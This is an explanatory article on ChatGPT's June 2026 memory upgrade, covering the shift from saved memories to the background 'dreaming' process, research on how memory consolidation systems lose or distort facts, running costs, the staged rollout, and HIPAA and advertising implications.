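# ChatGPT's June 2026 Memory Upgrade

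## What ChatGPT's memory is and what changed in June 2026

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has a memory feature that carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. For example, a user who mentions being vegetarian in March can get vegetarian dinner ideas in May without repeating it. From 2024, the feature relied mainly on saved memories, a list of short, separate items such as a name, a job or a dietary rule. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began replacing that list with a system that uses a background process, which the company calls "dreaming", to build and keep revising a picture of each user from past chats. ChatGPT's settings and help pages call the new system "improved memory". OpenAI has documented what the feature does and which settings control it, but very little about how it works.

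### Memory as stored text

The language model that writes ChatGPT's answers retains nothing about the people who use it. OpenAI sets the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers, during training, and answering a user doesn't change them. The model writes each answer using those weights and the text the application supplies at that moment, which has a maximum length called the context window. Within a single chat, the application supplies the earlier messages again at every turn, so ChatGPT can refer to something the user typed ten minutes ago. A new chat begins without those messages, so for a long time users had to start over. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s memory explained* describes a chatbot that worked from the current message and a few earlier ones and lost many details as soon as the chat ended.

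ChatGPT can't solve this by pasting a user's whole history into every new chat, because a long history won't fit in the context window. In August 2025, the limit for GPT-5 Thinking, then OpenAI's main reasoning model, was 196,000 tokens, according to the company's *ChatGPT release notes*. A token is a word or part of one, so the limit was roughly 150,000 English words, which a heavy user can use up well within a year or two. Even a single long paste can take up much of the context window, which is partly why, by late June 2026, ChatGPT was converting any paste of more than 10,000 characters into an attachment on all its personal plans.

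A memory system therefore works with a much smaller body of text about the user. It keeps that text outside the model and places some of it in the context window alongside the user's message. A stored line reading "the user is vegetarian" then affects the answer much as if the user had just typed it. OpenAI's description of its own system is consistent with this general technique. *Dreaming*, the company's post announcing the June 2026 release, describes the background process as a way to supply "the freshest, most relevant context" to conversations. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, also thinks of memory as text added to the context. He wants to know what goes into his context so he can predict its effect on the model, and his main complaint about ChatGPT's memory has been that he can't see enough of it.

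Users can read, correct and delete stored text. They could not do this with a model's weights, and there is no comparably simple way to remove one person's dinner preferences from a trained model. *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, explains how to delete a single saved memory and states that OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Model training is separate from memory and has its own setting, "Improve the model for everyone." While it is on, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models. This training can influence the weights of later models that serve all users, but ChatGPT does not rely on it to recall a particular user's preferences in later chats.

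### From saved memories to dreaming

Before ChatGPT had memory, users could carry their preferences into later conversations with custom instructions, which OpenAI introduced in July 2023. Custom instructions change only when the user edits them. With memory, ChatGPT writes some of the saved text itself.

OpenAI announced a test of memory on 13 February 2024, with a small portion of free users and of subscribers to Plus, its $20-a-month plan. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details on its own, and they could view and delete these memories in settings. The memories were not linked to the chats they came from, so deleting a chat did not delete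 them.

Saved memories launched for Plus subscribers on 29 April 2024, except in Europe and Korea. By 5 September 2024, they had also reached Free, Team and Enterprise users. By then, OpenAI had also used feedback from the test to add a "Memory updated" notice to tell users when ChatGPT had stored something.

A larger change followed on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on past conversations as well as the list. Plus users and subscribers to Pro, the most expensive personal plan, got it first. From then on, memory had two settings. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines "Reference saved memories" as covering details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, and "Reference chat history" as letting it use information from past chats. For example, if someone once wrote that they like Thai food, ChatGPT might use that preference when they later ask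 what to have for lunch. OpenAI cautions there that chat history does not retain every detail, and recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember.

At the time, OpenAI described chat history as "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats". In its June 2026 post, OpenAI calls the process that produced them Dreaming V0, the first version of dreaming. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, OpenAI's personalization lead, said in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) that the first version of memory had worked like a personalized notebook and that the 2025 expansion made it more automatic. Willison called the result a dossier, which ChatGPT compiled from a user's previous interactions and applied to every future chat. The feature arrived in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland in May 2025, off by default.

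Free users received a lighter version from 3 June 2025, when ChatGPT started to reference their recent conversations. OpenAI said this would give "short term continuity", while Plus and Pro users got a longer-term understanding. The last step before the new system came on 5 May 2026, when OpenAI introduced Sources on all its personal plans. Sources is a list that can appear under an answer, showing which past chats, saved memories or other material contributed to it. The same update also made searching past conversations faster for Plus and Pro users.

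### Why OpenAI moved away from the list

OpenAI built the 2026 system to deal with problems of staleness, correctness and scalability, all of which affected saved memories.

Very little got onto the list of saved memories. ChatGPT added to it only during a conversation, and OpenAI says it relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The company compares this to talking with someone who "took a few notes" and forgot the rest. OpenAI described the feature more favorably in its 2024 announcement, saying ChatGPT would also pick up details by itself. The two descriptions can both be true if ChatGPT rarely saved details unprompted, but OpenAI doesn't say how many memories users dictated and how many ChatGPT chose.

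Memories that made it onto the list tended to stay there unchanged. OpenAI's FAQ at launch, which the technology site Thurrott quoted, illustrates the problem with two contradictory memories, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Each was presumably true when the user wrote it. Nothing on the list connects them, so both remain, and a request for this week's exercise plan may produce a twenty-mile run. Wadsworth Kaplan had used marathon training as her example of memory working well in the Axios interview a year earlier, saying that ChatGPT should remember the training and help with it in other conversations.

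The same two memories show how the three problems differ. The marathon entry would have gone stale the day after the race even without an injury. Correctness suffers when the model has to answer from both entries. Neither fault matters much to a user with a dozen entries who is willing to delete one now and then, and the old system depended on users doing so. But OpenAI was running memory for "hundreds of millions of users and multi-year time horizons", and few people will keep deleting old entries for years. Automating the upkeep means running a process for every account at a cost the company can afford, and until 2026 OpenAI could not do this for free users to a standard it was satisfied with.

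Dreaming V0 had already reduced the staleness somewhat by adding context from chat history that the list lacked. But it was a supplement to saved memories, and OpenAI concedes that it "was never sufficient as a standalone memory system".

In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user describes having used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and calls the explicit list a big part of the reason for choosing ChatGPT over rivals such as Claude. One post can't show how common that use was, but the list did work well for rules, because entries stayed the same until the user changed them. That was a nuisance only for temporary facts, such as a sprained ankle.

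### The release of 4 June 2026

The main change was Dreaming V3, which took over from saved memories and Dreaming V0. (OpenAI's account of the history goes straight from V0 to V3.) ChatGPT now updates its memories automatically as time passes and a user's circumstances change. A new memory summary page outlines what ChatGPT may use to personalize answers. Users can correct it, add to it, and specify which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. Plus and Pro users got twice as much memory capacity, though OpenAI's release notes don't give the old or new figure. Users who preferred the old list could return to it in the settings. Custom instructions and temporary chats, which do not create or update memories, stayed the same. OpenAI also reported better results on its own memory tests and lower computing costs, which made dreaming practical to offer on the Free plan. Plus and Pro users in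 the United States had access on the first day. Free users, subscribers to the low-cost Go plan, and other countries were due to follow in the coming weeks.

The most visible difference for users was in how ChatGPT presented its memories. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a change from a bulleted list of facts to a coherent prose profile, split into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI's published picture of the summary page fits this description. But OpenAI calls the page a summary of the memories that dreaming produces, so the system may store them in a different form.

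### What free users already had

A few free users took part in the first test of memory in February 2024, and free users have had saved memories since that September. When the chat history feature reached European subscribers in May 2025, OpenAI's release notes still listed saved memories as the only kind available on the Free plan. ChatGPT began making light use of free users' recent chats that June. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory feature is getting smarter*, therefore wrongly reported that memory was "coming to free users for the first time".

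Dreaming was new to Free users in 2026. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) correctly reported that OpenAI was bringing this memory system to the Free plan. Free users previously had a list of memories that grew mostly on request, plus some carry-over from recent conversations. Dreaming replaces these with a profile that ChatGPT assembles and revises without being asked.

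OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the 2025 memory feature for free users ran on dreaming. The company wrote in June 2026 that it was "only now able to offer Free users a version that meets our quality bar". This could mean that the earlier feature ran on something else, or that it ran on a reduced form of dreaming that OpenAI did not think good enough to count. OpenAI has described the earlier feature only as a "lightweight version" of what paying users had.

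## How the background process writes and revises memories

OpenAI has described dreaming only in a few paragraphs of its June 2026 post and some lines on its help page. These outline the process without explaining the mechanism, but researchers and companies have published several systems that do a similar job, and a series of papers from 2026 measures how such systems fail.

### From past chats to a memory state

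Dreaming draws on the user's chat history. OpenAI says it lets ChatGPT "learn from many conversations" and makes it easier to pick up things that users mention in passing. If someone asks about an underwater camera housing in one chat and strobes in another, a process that reads both can assemble a description of their camera setup, even though neither chat contains the full description and the user never asked ChatGPT to remember it. In one of the company's demonstrations, ChatGPT draws on its memory of the user's camera, its housing and two models of strobe to answer a question about "my underwater photography setup". Temporary chats and new messages in chats the user has locked don't contribute to memory.

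Dreaming runs outside the conversation, whereas ChatGPT wrote saved memories during it, usually after a strong cue such as the word "remember". During a chat, ChatGPT has to decide immediately whether a remark will matter later, but a background process can wait to see if the remark comes up again. The process can also change a memory that the user hasn't touched for weeks.

The background process selects, combines and rewrites information between reading chats and writing memories. OpenAI describes this work with the verbs "curate" and "synthesize". According to its help page, memory doesn't keep every detail of every conversation, so the process must select what to keep. The new system maintains "a broader summary of relevant context" where the old one had separate items, so the process must also combine information. Information drawn from chat history can change as ChatGPT updates what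 is most useful to remember, so the process must rewrite some of it.

The background process produces what OpenAI calls the memory state, the remembered information that ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI warns on its help page that memory updates can take time to propagate, which fits a process that runs on its own schedule. It also says there that if users turn Memory off and later turn it on again, ChatGPT may create new remembered information from chats still in their history. The process can evidently use older conversations as well as the latest one.

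### The Singapore trip

OpenAI uses the example of a trip to explain how memories are revised. In spring, a user mentions that they will be in Singapore for work in July. The correct memory is then "You're going to Singapore in July", which helps with packing lists and hotel searches. In July, the user writes that they are in Singapore and need somewhere to have dinner tonight. Their current location is now the useful fact, because it determines which restaurants are nearby and what time it is. After the user flies home, both statements are false, and dreaming should have changed the memory to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The revision changes the tense and adds the year, since "July" alone becomes ambiguous once the month is over.

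The middle memory, that the user is in Singapore, is the most harmful to leave unrevised. In OpenAI's demonstration of a stale memory, a user asks for takeout that is still open. ChatGPT replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends McDonald's delivery and some all-night prata shops. The user is at home in California, where it is Saturday afternoon. Apart from the location, the answer is sensible. The request doesn't mention a place, so ChatGPT took the location from memory and used it to determine the time zone, opening hours and restaurants. In the corrected version, ChatGPT uses the user's home near Portola Valley and suggests a tavern with takeout until 9:30 that evening.

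OpenAI says that memories update "as time passes" but doesn't say what triggers a particular revision. The user may mention being back, or the process may compare the date in a memory with today's date. The wording suggests that the date alone can be enough. If so, the process will record a visit that didn't happen if the user's employer cancels the trip in June and the user never brings it up again. That is arguably worse than a stale plan, which was at least true when ChatGPT wrote it. A more careful revision would say that the user had planned to go.

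### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI hasn't said which model does the dreaming or whether the same model writes ChatGPT's answers. It also hasn't said when or how often the process runs, or whether memories are stored as dated records, one long document or something else. Nor has it explained how dreaming resolves conflicts, such as whether the newer statement always takes precedence or whether an explicit instruction overrides something ChatGPT inferred.

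It is also unclear what V1 and V2 were, since the version numbers jump from V0 to V3. They may have been internal experiments, or they may have run in ChatGPT at some point between April 2025 and June 2026 without an announcement.

It is also unknown whether each run starts again from the original chats or edits the memory state from the previous run. The choice affects reliability, since published experiments suggest that the two methods perform very differently over time.

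### Published designs for background memory

The systems below are examples of how groups other than OpenAI have built this kind of process. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that ChatGPT uses any of them.

*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the general idea. Normally, a language model receives context *c* and a question *q* together and does all its reasoning while the user waits. But *c* is often available long before *q*, so the model can use the idle time to turn *c* into a processed version, *c′*, and later answer from *q* and *c′* with much less computation. The model can reuse *c′* for many questions. In a chatbot's memory, *c* would be the chat history and *c′* the memory state.

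*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, on reasoning benchmarks, the technique cut the computation needed at answering time roughly fivefold for the same accuracy. It works best when the context makes the questions predictable. A chat history doesn't predict questions very well, because a user may next ask about tax, a recipe or a sick dog, so the process that writes the memory has to estimate what will matter.

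Researchers can put those guesses into plain instructions. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), a language model rewrites a personal assistant's memory every night, using a prompt that the paper prints in full. The model receives the existing memory and the day's transcript, and is told that the transcript will be gone tomorrow. Its instructions are to keep whatever came up more than once or was emotional, surprising or new, and to merge the day's events into existing memories. When something has changed, it should keep the newer version and note the change. Details that came up only once may fade. Each item has a score, and when the memory exceeds its size limit, the lowest-scoring items lose their details first.

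These instructions would work well for the Singapore trip, since they include noting changes such as the return home, but less well for a nut allergy the user mentioned once, in passing, while asking for a cake recipe.

*MindMemOS* (2026) describes a more selective procedure, also called dreaming. For each recent record it hasn't yet consolidated, the system fetches the active memories about the same person, place or thing, so it compares a small cluster instead of the whole store. A first call to a language model looks for problems in the cluster, such as conflicts, duplicates, fragments that belong together and entries of little value. A second call produces a cautious plan for fixing each problem, such as merging two memories, updating one or archiving one. The system records where each consolidated memory came from, so a person could later trace "went to Singapore" back to the original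 entries.

In both designs, people specify how the consolidating model should behave, whereas *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) trains the model to consolidate. One component writes memories quickly after each session, and a second, slower one learns to rewrite groups of them offline. Although trained only on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the second component also worked on household and web-browsing tasks. The system matched or beat the strongest alternatives tested while keeping a much smaller memory. Success at those tasks is easier to score than success at remembering a person, so it's unclear how well the training method would work for a product like ChatGPT.

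### One algorithm in full

Mem0, which makes memory software for AI applications, has published the rule its system used to update memories. The system processes each exchange as it arrives, so its timing is closer to saved memories than to dreaming. But a background process has to make the same decisions about what to add, change and remove.

As Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe it, the system works in two phases. In the first, a language model reads the latest message and reply, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation. From these it extracts a list of candidate facts. In the second phase, the system takes each candidate and retrieves the ten stored memories closest to it in meaning. The model then selects one of four operations, in this order:

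1. If no stored memory resembles the fact, ADD it under a new identifier.
2. If the fact contradicts a stored memory, DELETE that memory.
3. If the fact adds to a stored memory, UPDATE that memory by putting the new text in place of the old, provided the new text contains more information.
4. In all other cases, do nothing (NOOP).

After the last candidate, the system returns the updated store.

Suppose the store holds three memories about a user: "Is going to Singapore in July", "Likes photographing wildlife" and "Lives near San Francisco". In August the user writes that they are back home near San Francisco after the Singapore trip, that they loved photographing birds there and that they have become vegetarian. The model might extract four facts, with these results:

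| Candidate fact | Closest stored memory | Operation | Effect on the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is vegetarian | None | ADD | Gains a new memory |
| Likes photographing wildlife, especially birds | Likes photographing wildlife | UPDATE | The longer text replaces the shorter one |
| Lives near San Francisco | Lives near San Francisco | NOOP | No change |
| Is back from Singapore | Is going to Singapore in July | DELETE | Loses the July trip |

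The last row shows a flaw in the DELETE step, which, as written, removes the old memory without storing the fact that contradicted it. The assistant will no longer treat the trip as a future event, but it will also have no record that the user went. If the model had classed the new fact as an addition instead of a contradiction, the store would contain "Is back from Singapore", which at least preserves the visit.

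The algorithm also runs only when a message arrives. If the user never mentions Singapore again, "Is going to Singapore in July" stays in the store indefinitely. Chhikara and colleagues handle time when the system answers a question. Their memories have timestamps, and they prompt the answering model to work out dates from them and to prefer the most recent memory when two disagree.

Mem0 abandoned part of this design a year later. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key information and that deletions removed facts that became relevant later. The new version only adds memories. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it keeps both facts, so the assistant can still understand a reference to "my old neighborhood". On LongMemEval, a test of memory across many chat sessions, Mem0's score for handling updated facts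 rose from 79.5 to 93.6, and its score for reasoning about time rose from 51.1 to 97.0. Mem0 changed its search method in the same release, so these gains can't all be attributed to the end of overwriting.

A system that keeps every memory has to resolve contradictions when it reads memories instead of when it writes them. On BEAM, a larger benchmark, the new system scored 35.7 for resolving contradictions in histories of a million tokens, its worst result among ten categories at that size. *StaleBench* (2026) gives one reason. A search by similarity of meaning can hardly tell an old statement from a new one when both name the person or thing in the question. It returned the outdated version 53% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

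### Details that disappear

A system that rewrites chats into something shorter will lose information, and it has to choose what to lose before it knows what the user will ask. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) puts this formally. Let *X* be the original history, *Z* the compressed memory made from it and *A* the answer to some future question. Then

*I*(*A*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*),

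where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The memory can't reveal more about the answer than the history did. It may reveal just as much, if the compression happened to spare the right details. The details most at risk are those that looked minor at the time, such as exact amounts, dates, units and options the user rejected.

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests which step of a memory system loses such details. It divides the process into summarizing, storing and retrieving, and attributes each error to the step that caused it. If a user says they are "deathly allergic to peanuts" and the system stores "allergic to peanuts", that is a summary failure. If the system never replaces "Dan likes pizza" after Dan comes to hate it, that is a storage failure. If the right memory exists but doesn't reach the model when needed, that is a retrieval failure.

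One of their tasks tests memory for conditions. A short essay mentions, among other things, that a man called Thorne builds miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The researchers later ask if he would start one at 5 out of 10. In one recorded failure, the retrieved memories included the facts that Thorne builds automatons and keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. The model answered that he probably wouldn't start a full build but might tinker, when the correct answer was no. In a harder version, the essay spreads the rule over three separate sentences. All four systems in the study, including Mem0, compressed those essays too much.

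Garg and colleagues also classified 364 memories by hand to check their automatic grader. By their count, the systems handled 150 correctly, never stored 56, stored 52 without a critical detail, and stored 106 properly but failed to retrieve them. About 30% of the memories were therefore missing or incomplete before anyone asked a question. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke errors, so the proportion in everyday use is probably lower, and none of the four systems is ChatGPT's.

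Two remedies helped little. Giving the memory systems a stronger language model rarely improved their scores and sometimes lowered them, because the memories became wordier. But at least three of the four models compared were small, so this result may not hold for leading models. Storing every conversation word for word eliminated summary failures, since nothing was summarized, but made scattered facts harder to find.

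For a personal assistant, it matters most which details are lost. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes current systems as alternating between storing everything and compressing so heavily that rare but vital facts disappear. One approach it suggests is a probation period, in which new memories would stay in a temporary buffer until the system had checked them again, removed duplicates and rated their importance. The system would still have to recognize that an allergy is important when the user has mentioned it only once.

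### Guesses that harden into facts

People hedge when they write about themselves, saying that they might be lactose intolerant or that they are thinking of moving to Lisbon. A process that shortens text tends to drop words like "might" because they take up space and rarely contain the answer to a later question.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two commercial products, Mem0 and LangMem, with a casual remark that a colleague called Alice had been promoted to administrator. In all ten trials, both products stored the remark as a settled fact about her access rights, while a control system that kept the original wording never did. Five models were also tested on using the memory to decide on requests for access. Each wrongly approved 81% of requests when the memory was a flat statement that Alice was an administrator, but between zero and 40%, depending on the model, when the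 sentence included "probably".

Memories drawn from everyday conversation seem especially likely to lose the signs of how certain a claim was. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) cites an earlier count in which this happened to 55% of memories drawn from conversational hearsay, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. Chats with an assistant are surely more like the hearsay than the email.

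The same paper tests a simple remedy. The system writes the claim, its source, its certainty and its date as separate labeled fields, instead of leaving "unconfirmed" in brackets at the end of a sentence. Under very tight limits on length, one model preserved the uncertainty in 30% of cases with the fields and 14% without them. A second model preserved it in 56% with the fields and 41% without. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help. Even with the fields, the first model lost the uncertainty, or the whole claim, in 70% of cases.

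A memory can also record a plan as something already under way. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked 400 memories written by two existing systems against the conversations available at the time. Between 17% and 21% remained unsupported even after a search of the earlier history. In one case, a woman hoped to establish a sports academy and her social circle was generally supportive, but the stored memory described her as actively building the academy with their support. Each part of that memory had some basis in what she said, but the conversations didn't support the combined claim.

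This finding is awkward for OpenAI, which wants dreaming to turn "going" into "went". The Singapore revision and the academy error both change a plan into an event, but they differ in whether there is evidence that the event took place. Liu and Zhao also tried having a second model check memories before the system saved them. The check let through 59% to 90% of the unsupported memories, depending on the model and the method.

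### Outdated facts kept and true facts overwritten

Rewriting is supposed to fix stale memories, and it does so fairly reliably when the user mentions the change. Kwon ran a version of the Alice test in which Alice really had been promoted but later lost her access. When the conversation included the correction, both Mem0 and LangMem updated the memory, and the model wrongly approved none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the old fact stayed, and the model wrongly approved 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Dreaming has an advantage because it reads many chats, and one of them may contain the correction, but it will still miss a change the user never mentions.

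Some changes fall between those cases because users only imply them. For example, a person who once said they live in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, or someone who cycles to work every day writes, months later, that they broke a leg playing basketball. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) places 400 such situations in long chat histories and tests each with three kinds of question. For the cyclist, the first asks whether the user still commutes by bike. The second assumes they do and requests a bike maintenance plan. The third requests a commuting plan for the week. The best of the models and memory systems tested got 55.2% right overall. Many found the newer information but failed to act on it.

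The broken leg poses the same problem as the marathon and the sprained ankle, and it shows why a simple rule such as "the newest statement wins" isn't enough. The cycling memory is still true, but the injury suspends it for a few months. A process that ignores the injury will recommend a bike route, and one that deletes the cycling habit won't have it on record when the leg has healed. A good memory would record both the habit and the injury, along with roughly how long a broken leg takes to heal.

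Evidence that systems overwrite true facts is thinner. Garg and colleagues expected overwriting and wrote tests in which a user likes several kinds of hat or yoga, preferences that a system might mistake for contradictions. Most of the failures were in retrieval. The systems had kept the separate preferences but didn't retrieve them all together. Overwriting does occur, though. Mem0 cited it as one reason for dropping its UPDATE operation. In *StaleBench*, a system called ERASE corrected the outdated entry as intended but also changed a neighboring fact when it ran on a smaller model.

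### Errors that build up over many rewrites

Each time a system revises its memories, it exposes them to these risks again. Liu and Zhao followed a set of memories through repeated rounds of extraction and rewriting. With Google's Gemma model, 8.4% had the wrong timing after the first extraction, and 15.8% misstated whether something was planned, uncertain or done. By the fourth round, the figures were 69.7% and 78.1%. With Alibaba's Qwen model, both figures exceeded 90%. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not have caused all of the increase.

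*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of repeated revision on 19 visual puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions. When it wrote them in one pass over the whole set, it still solved all 19 puzzles. When it revised its notes after each puzzle, its success rate fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. Both sets of notes came from the same correct solutions, so the repeated revision caused the drop. The paper suggests that early mistakes become part of the text the model uses to write the next version.

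More capable models showed the same pattern. In a longer test, Zhang and colleagues let each model manage its own notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, it reached 80% but had fallen to 68% after 400 steps. Agents did better when they could keep the raw records and didn't have to summarize them.

Puzzle lessons have to generalize, and much of the damage came from lessons that became too general or mixed up different kinds of puzzle. A fact about a person, such as "is vegetarian", doesn't need to generalize, so it should be more likely to stay accurate when copied. A profile that ChatGPT condenses from years of chats about work, health and family is more vulnerable to these errors, because it contains judgments about what those chats have in common.

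OpenAI has not said whether each dreaming run rereads the original chats or edits the previous memory state, so it is unclear how much of this applies to dreaming. Rereading would resemble the single pass that held up well, although years of conversation are too long to read in one go and expensive to read repeatedly. Editing would resemble the method that decayed. Dreaming could also combine the two, with frequent small edits and an occasional rebuild from the chats. ChatGPT has the material for a rebuild, since the original conversations stay in a user's history until the user deletes them.

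## What the system costs to run and who has it

A chatbot without memory uses computing power only while someone is talking to it. Dreaming also uses computing power between conversations, when a language model reads each user's chats and rewrites the memory. If the user who went to Singapore flies home and doesn't open ChatGPT for three weeks, revising the memory when the trip ends means OpenAI pays for a correction the user doesn't need yet. OpenAI could delay the revision until the user comes back, but it hasn't said how it treats inactive accounts.

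### How the cost grows

Most of the text that such a process handles is the chats it reads, since the memory it writes is much shorter. If *U* is the number of users, *r* the number of runs per user each month and *t* the number of tokens the model reads in each run, then

tokens read per month = *U* × *r* × *t*.

The calculation below is hypothetical and uses no numbers from OpenAI. It assumes that reading a million tokens costs 10 cents and leaves out the cost of writing memories and using them in answers.

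| Hypothetical case | Users | Runs per user per month | Tokens per run | Monthly cost | Cost after a fivefold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 4 | 20,000 | $0.8 million | $0.16 million |
| Five times the users | 500 million | 4 | 20,000 | $4 million | $0.8 million |
| Daily updates | 100 million | 30 | 20,000 | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| Ten times the text | 100 million | 4 | 200,000 | $8 million | $1.6 million |
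| All three changes | 500 million | 30 | 200,000 | $300 million | $60 million |

A fivefold cut lets the company serve five times as many users for the original $0.8 million, but it would not offset a tenfold increase in text. Even in the last row, the cost per person before the cut is only 60 cents a month, or 3% of a $20 Plus subscription. Free users pay no subscription to cover it.

The amount of text also grows as a user's history accumulates. Suppose a user's chats total 20,000 tokens a month and the process runs monthly. If it reads only the new chats, it reads 480,000 tokens in two years, plus the existing memory each time. If it rereads the whole history, it reads 20,000 tokens in the first month, 40,000 in the second and 480,000 in the twenty-fourth, for a total of 6 million. That is roughly twelve times as much, and the gap keeps widening. But reading only the new chats is closer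 to the step-by-step revision that made the notes worse in Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

### The fivefold reduction and the doubled capacity

OpenAI reports that it has cut "the compute required to serve dreaming to Free users by approximately 5x", to about a fifth of the earlier amount. The company gives no absolute figure in money, energy or processor time, so outsiders can't tell whether dreaming still takes a lot of computing power. It also doesn't say which version it used for comparison, which could be Dreaming V0 or an early build of V3 that never reached users.

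The claim covers only Free users, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it made the saving. It could have made the software more efficient without affecting quality. It could also have run the process less often or read less of each user's history, which could leave memories less current or less detailed. OpenAI says Free users get "a version" of dreaming that is practical to serve at scale, so it may be lighter than the paid version.

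OpenAI says the same improvements allowed it to double memory capacity on the Plus and Pro plans, but its release notes don't define the unit. It could be the length of the stored text, the number of remembered details or the amount of history that dreaming reads. Most likely, the memory state itself can be twice as large. The doubling probably doesn't apply to which past chats ChatGPT can consult, because chat history has no separate storage limit, according to OpenAI's help page. A larger memory state would take more computing power to maintain, so the extra capacity may have used some of the saving.

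### The rollout after launch

OpenAI released the new system in stages, and its release notes give dates for only some of them.

| Plan | What OpenAI announced | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Plus and Pro in the United States | Access on the web and in the latest mobile apps | 4 June |
| Plus and Pro in other countries | Access over the weeks after launch | None published |
| Free and Go | Access over the weeks after launch | None published |
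| Business and Edu | Gradual rollout at no additional cost | 25 June |
| Enterprise | About two weeks of early access for workspaces whose admins turned it on, then on by default unless an admin opts out | 25 June |

On 12 June, OpenAI wrote that the memory updates were "still rolling out across ChatGPT plans and countries" and that ChatGPT would notify users when they got access. It has not published a completion date. OpenAI did not report the end of the rollout or list the additional countries in its release notes up to 30 October, or in the later entries, up to 2 December, copied in Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*. In late October, it still warned on its help page that memory features could vary by plan and region, and that a missing setting might not be available for an account yet.

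The rollout may still be complete, since OpenAI chose to tell users individually inside ChatGPT. But the company sometimes announces when a feature reaches the cheaper plans. For example, it published a note on 2 October when Finances, which lets users connect their bank accounts, expanded to Free and Go users in the United States. It has published no similar note for memory, so it is unclear how many Free users have dreaming.

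OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* give the dates for organizations. Under the Enterprise schedule, an eligible company whose admins did nothing would have moved to improved memory by about the second week of July. Admins and individual employees can still switch back to saved memories. The change doesn't affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own memory.

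### Healthcare and other regulated workspaces

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires healthcare providers to sign a business associate agreement with any supplier that handles pat
 information for them. OpenAI signs these agreements, but they don't cover improved memory. The feature is therefore off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces with a special configuration for regulated organizations. Admins can turn it on for the whole workspace or for particular roles, but OpenAI says members should not enter protected health information while using it.

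OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists "Use improved memory" as not covered, along with cloud-based web browsing by ChatGPT's agent. By contrast, in January 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* listed the older "Memory" feature among the functions of its healthcare and regulated workspaces, where features that don't support HIPAA compliance are off by default.

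OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that dreaming copies information out of the chat where someone entered it. If a nurse asks ChatGPT about a patient's medication, the drug and the diagnosis could enter the memory state and appear later in a chat about a different patient. The hospital would then have to account for the remembered copy as well as the original chat.

A workspace can limit this spread with project-only memory, which prevents chats inside a project and chats outside it from drawing on each other. But OpenAI says the rule on health information still applies with this setting. A clinic that follows the rule can't give improved memory to staff who discuss patients with ChatGPT, though they would probably benefit most from not having to repeat themselves.

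### Memory and advertising

OpenAI shows ads to Free users and Go subscribers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that keeping these two plans fast and reliable requires significant infrastructure, which the ads help fund. OpenAI hasn't said whether ad revenue funds dreaming in particular. The ads began in the United States on 9 February 2026 and started to appear in the UK on 4 June, the day of the memory release. By mid-August they had reached eight countries outside the United States, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced 31 more, which would bring the total to 40, including the United States.

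OpenAI can use memories and recent chats to choose ads when both ad personalization and memory are on, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. A user who once mentioned a new puppy could therefore see an ad for dog food weeks later. Clicking or hiding an ad doesn't add anything to memory.

Users can stop ChatGPT from using past chats and memory to select ads by turning off "Past chats and memory" in the ad controls under Settings. Turning off "Personalize ads" ends all ad personalization, leaving ads that match the current chat. The help page doesn't state whether these switches are on by default, though its picture of the controls shows both on. Turning off memory itself also seems to keep it from being used for ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* found the ad setting for memory grayed out on an account with memory disabled.

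Free users can remove ads by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers don't have that option, so to remove ads they must move to Plus or Pro, or go back to Free.

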